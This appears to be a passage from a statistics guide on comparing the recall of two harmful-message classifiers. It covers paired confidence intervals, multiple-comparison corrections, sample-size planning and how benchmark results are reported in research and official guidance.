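This last condition matters when a new version rarely disagrees with the old one. If they agree on every positive, 54 positives are enough to put the Bonett-Price lower limit above −5 points. But if the new version really loses 5% of the catches and gains none, the two would still agree on all 54 positives 6.3% of the time. Tango's interval needs 73 positives, which lowers that risk to 2.4%, so it is the better choice for this kind of claim.

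The margin should reflect how much harm a loss of recall would do. If 2% of messages are harmful, a 5-point loss means missing 1,000 more harmful messages per million messages. The platform should also keep comparing new versions with a fixed reference model. If each release is allowed to be 5 points worse than the last, recall could fall 20 points over four releases without any of them failing the test.

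### Many models on one leaderboard

Ten models on a leaderboard make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and equally correlated, and the test set were large, at least one of the 45 ordinary 95% intervals would still exclude zero about 63% of the time.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of comparisons. This raises the multiplier of 1.96 in the interval formula:

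| Models | Pairs | Multiplier | Width relative to one comparison | Positives needed for the same margin | Wins needed if the other model has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.96 | 1.0 | 1.0 times | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.81 | 1.4 | 2.1 times | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 3.26 | 1.7 | 2.8 times | 13 |
| 40 | 780 | 4.00 | 2.0 | 4.2 times | 18 |

The last column gives the number of one-sided wins needed for a Bonett-Price interval to exclude zero when there are many positives. If A and B were two of ten models, their interval would be wider, from −10.6 to 34.4 points.

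The 780 comparisons in the last row come from Arawjo's example of a developer who tests eight models with five prompts each. Arawjo considers basic corrections too conservative when the results are strongly correlated. For intervals, the evalstats package uses the Šidák correction, which is barely less strict than Bonferroni (its multiplier for ten models is 3.25). For p-values, it uses step-down procedures, which relax the threshold after each rejection and so detect more gaps.

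Making fewer comparisons often helps more than choosing a more sophisticated correction. If the platform compares nine candidates only with its current classifier, it makes nine comparisons instead of 45, and the multiplier falls to 2.77. Yao and colleagues specified three primary tests before collecting their data and adjusted them with Holm's procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by three, the next by two and the largest by one.

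Yao and colleagues also compared English with 50 other languages. Each classifier handled a larger share of requests automatically in English than in any other language. To allow for 50 comparisons, they widened the intervals so that all 50 would contain the true gaps at once with 95% probability. The widened intervals still excluded zero for 44 to 47 of the languages, depending on the classifier.

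### Picking the best of several

Choosing the top scorer also tends to overstate its lead, because a model wins partly by being lucky on this test set. Suppose the platform tests ten new classifiers on its 40 harmful messages. All ten have a true recall of 80%, the same as the current classifier, and the correlation between any two is 0.5. By the normal approximation, the best of the ten will appear about 7 points better than the current one on average. With 400 harmful messages, the apparent lead would still be about 2 points.

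The Bonett-Price adjustment doesn't correct for this. The simplest solution is to choose the winner on one set of positives and estimate its lead on another. If the platform can't collect a second set, it should use the wider intervals for all ten comparisons and report how many candidates it tried.

### How many positives to plan for

Bonett and Price include a planning formula in their paper, intended for introductory courses. A simple formula follows from setting the Wald margin equal to the margin the analyst wants, m, and solving for the number of positives:

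n = (1.96/m)² × (u + v − (u − v)²).

Let u be the share of positives that only A would catch and v the share that only B would catch. Suppose the classifiers disagree on 15% of positives (u + v = 0.15), the gap is 5 points (u − v = 0.05), and the analyst wants a 95% interval with a margin of 5 points. The analyst then needs (1.96/0.05)² × (0.15 − 0.05²), or about 227 positives. If 2% of messages are harmful, reviewers would have to label around 11,350 messages to find that many.

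The Bonett-Price interval is slightly wider and needs about 236 positives for the same margin. The difference is larger when disagreements are rare. This table gives the number of positives needed for the Bonett-Price interval, assuming equal recalls, which requires the most:

| Share of positives with disagreement | Margin of 10 points | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
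| 5% | 37 | 103 | 514 |
| 15% | 66 | 240 | 1,450 |
| 30% | 118 | 464 | 2,884 |

For the first cell, the Wald formula gives only 20 positives, which would contain one disagreement on average.

The share of disagreements is usually the least certain input. The estimate from the platform's own data is 17.5%, but with only seven disagreements in 40, the Wilson interval runs from 8.7% to 31.9%. A 5-point margin could therefore require anywhere from about 150 to 490 positives. It is sensible to plan for a value in the upper part of that range or to update the plan once more labels are in.

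A margin of 5 points is also not enough to detect a 5-point gap reliably. The interval would run from about 0 to 10 points on average and would include zero about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant McNemar test, the usual formula is

n = (1.96√(u + v) + 0.84√(u + v − (u − v)²))² / (u − v)².

This gives about 470 positives, which would take 23,500 messages at 2% prevalence. About the same number of positives would give an 80% chance of showing that a new model is no more than 5 points worse, if the two models are equal and disagree on 15% of positives.

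### Collecting positives instead of items

Reviewers who label random messages spend 98% of their time on harmless ones. They also can't be sure how many positives they will find. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 227 positives, they would need to label about 12,600 messages instead of 11,350. They could also keep labeling until they reach 227.

Reviewers can label fewer messages if they draw them from a source where positives are more common. If 20% of the messages that users report are harmful, reviewers need to label only about 1,135 reports to find 227 positives. But the gap would then apply only to reported threats. Users may mostly report blatant threats, which both classifiers catch, and the gap could be quite different for threats that nobody reports.

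The platform could sample both reported and unreported messages and weight the results. Suppose half of all harmful messages are reported, and the reviewers have 200 positives from reports and 20 from a random sample of unreported messages. If the classifiers disagree equally often in both groups, these 220 positives give the same precision as about 73 drawn at random from all harmful messages, because the small group counts for half of the estimate. Finding another 20 unreported positives would improve precision much more than finding another 200 reported ones.

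### What researchers report now

Arawjo writes that only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025). The team started with 46,114 articles published at six machine-learning and language-processing conferences from 2018 to 2024. They used keyword searches, screening by a language model and manual checks to select 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and 29 experts reviewed these. Researchers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results in 16.0% of the 445 articles, or about 71.

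The percentage is approximate. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles, and their average agreement across all questions was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also covers only papers that present benchmarks and were published no later than 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reasonably cautions that the figure doesn't mean all the reported differences are noise. A 20-point gap on 5,000 questions is real even if the paper reports no interval.

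Later evidence suggests that the habit persists in some areas. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) found that 21 of 28 reports of results from studies of AI in hiring gave only point estimates. *FlyAOC* (2026) lists five influential benchmarks for AI agents, including SWE-bench and WebArena, whose papers report no formal intervals or significance tests, and attributes this to the cost of running the benchmarks. Cost explains why researchers don't repeat each task many times, but an interval for the variation between tasks needs no extra runs.

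Some recent benchmarks do better. *TerraBench* (2026) uses 2,000 bootstrap resamples of the items to get intervals for the paired differences between models. On its tool-use score, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads Qwen3.5-35B by 19.3 points, with an interval from 17.2 to 21.4. The bootstrap is reasonable for a gap that large on a graded score.

### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, for public comment. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's practices as preliminary and voluntary. One of the draft's three parts is about analyzing and reporting results. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), this part covers uncertainty and tells evaluators to "consider reporting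 both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Readers can calculate b and c from the item-level results.

In its July 2026 guidance, the Canadian AI Safety Institute says that almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals. It discusses them only for single scores, which leads it to compare overlapping intervals. The guidance would be more useful if it also recommended reporting an interval for the difference.

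Both institutes' countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), notes that the number of items affects statistical power and recommends checking it with a power analysis. For recall, that analysis should use the number of positives.

A second NIST report, announced in NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. The platform's interval is about the second kind, since there is no uncertainty about its own 40 messages, of which A caught five more than B. Bean and colleagues found that only 17.1% of benchmarks used any random sampling to choose their items, so a report should state what larger population, if any, the test items represent.

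### A sentence for the results section

The platform could report its comparison like this:

> A random sample of 2,000 messages contained 40 harmful ones. A caught 34 of them (85.0%) and B caught 29 (72.5%), a difference of 12.5 percentage points (95% Bonett-Price interval −1.6 to 25.4). Both caught 28, only A caught 6, only B caught 1, and neither caught 5.
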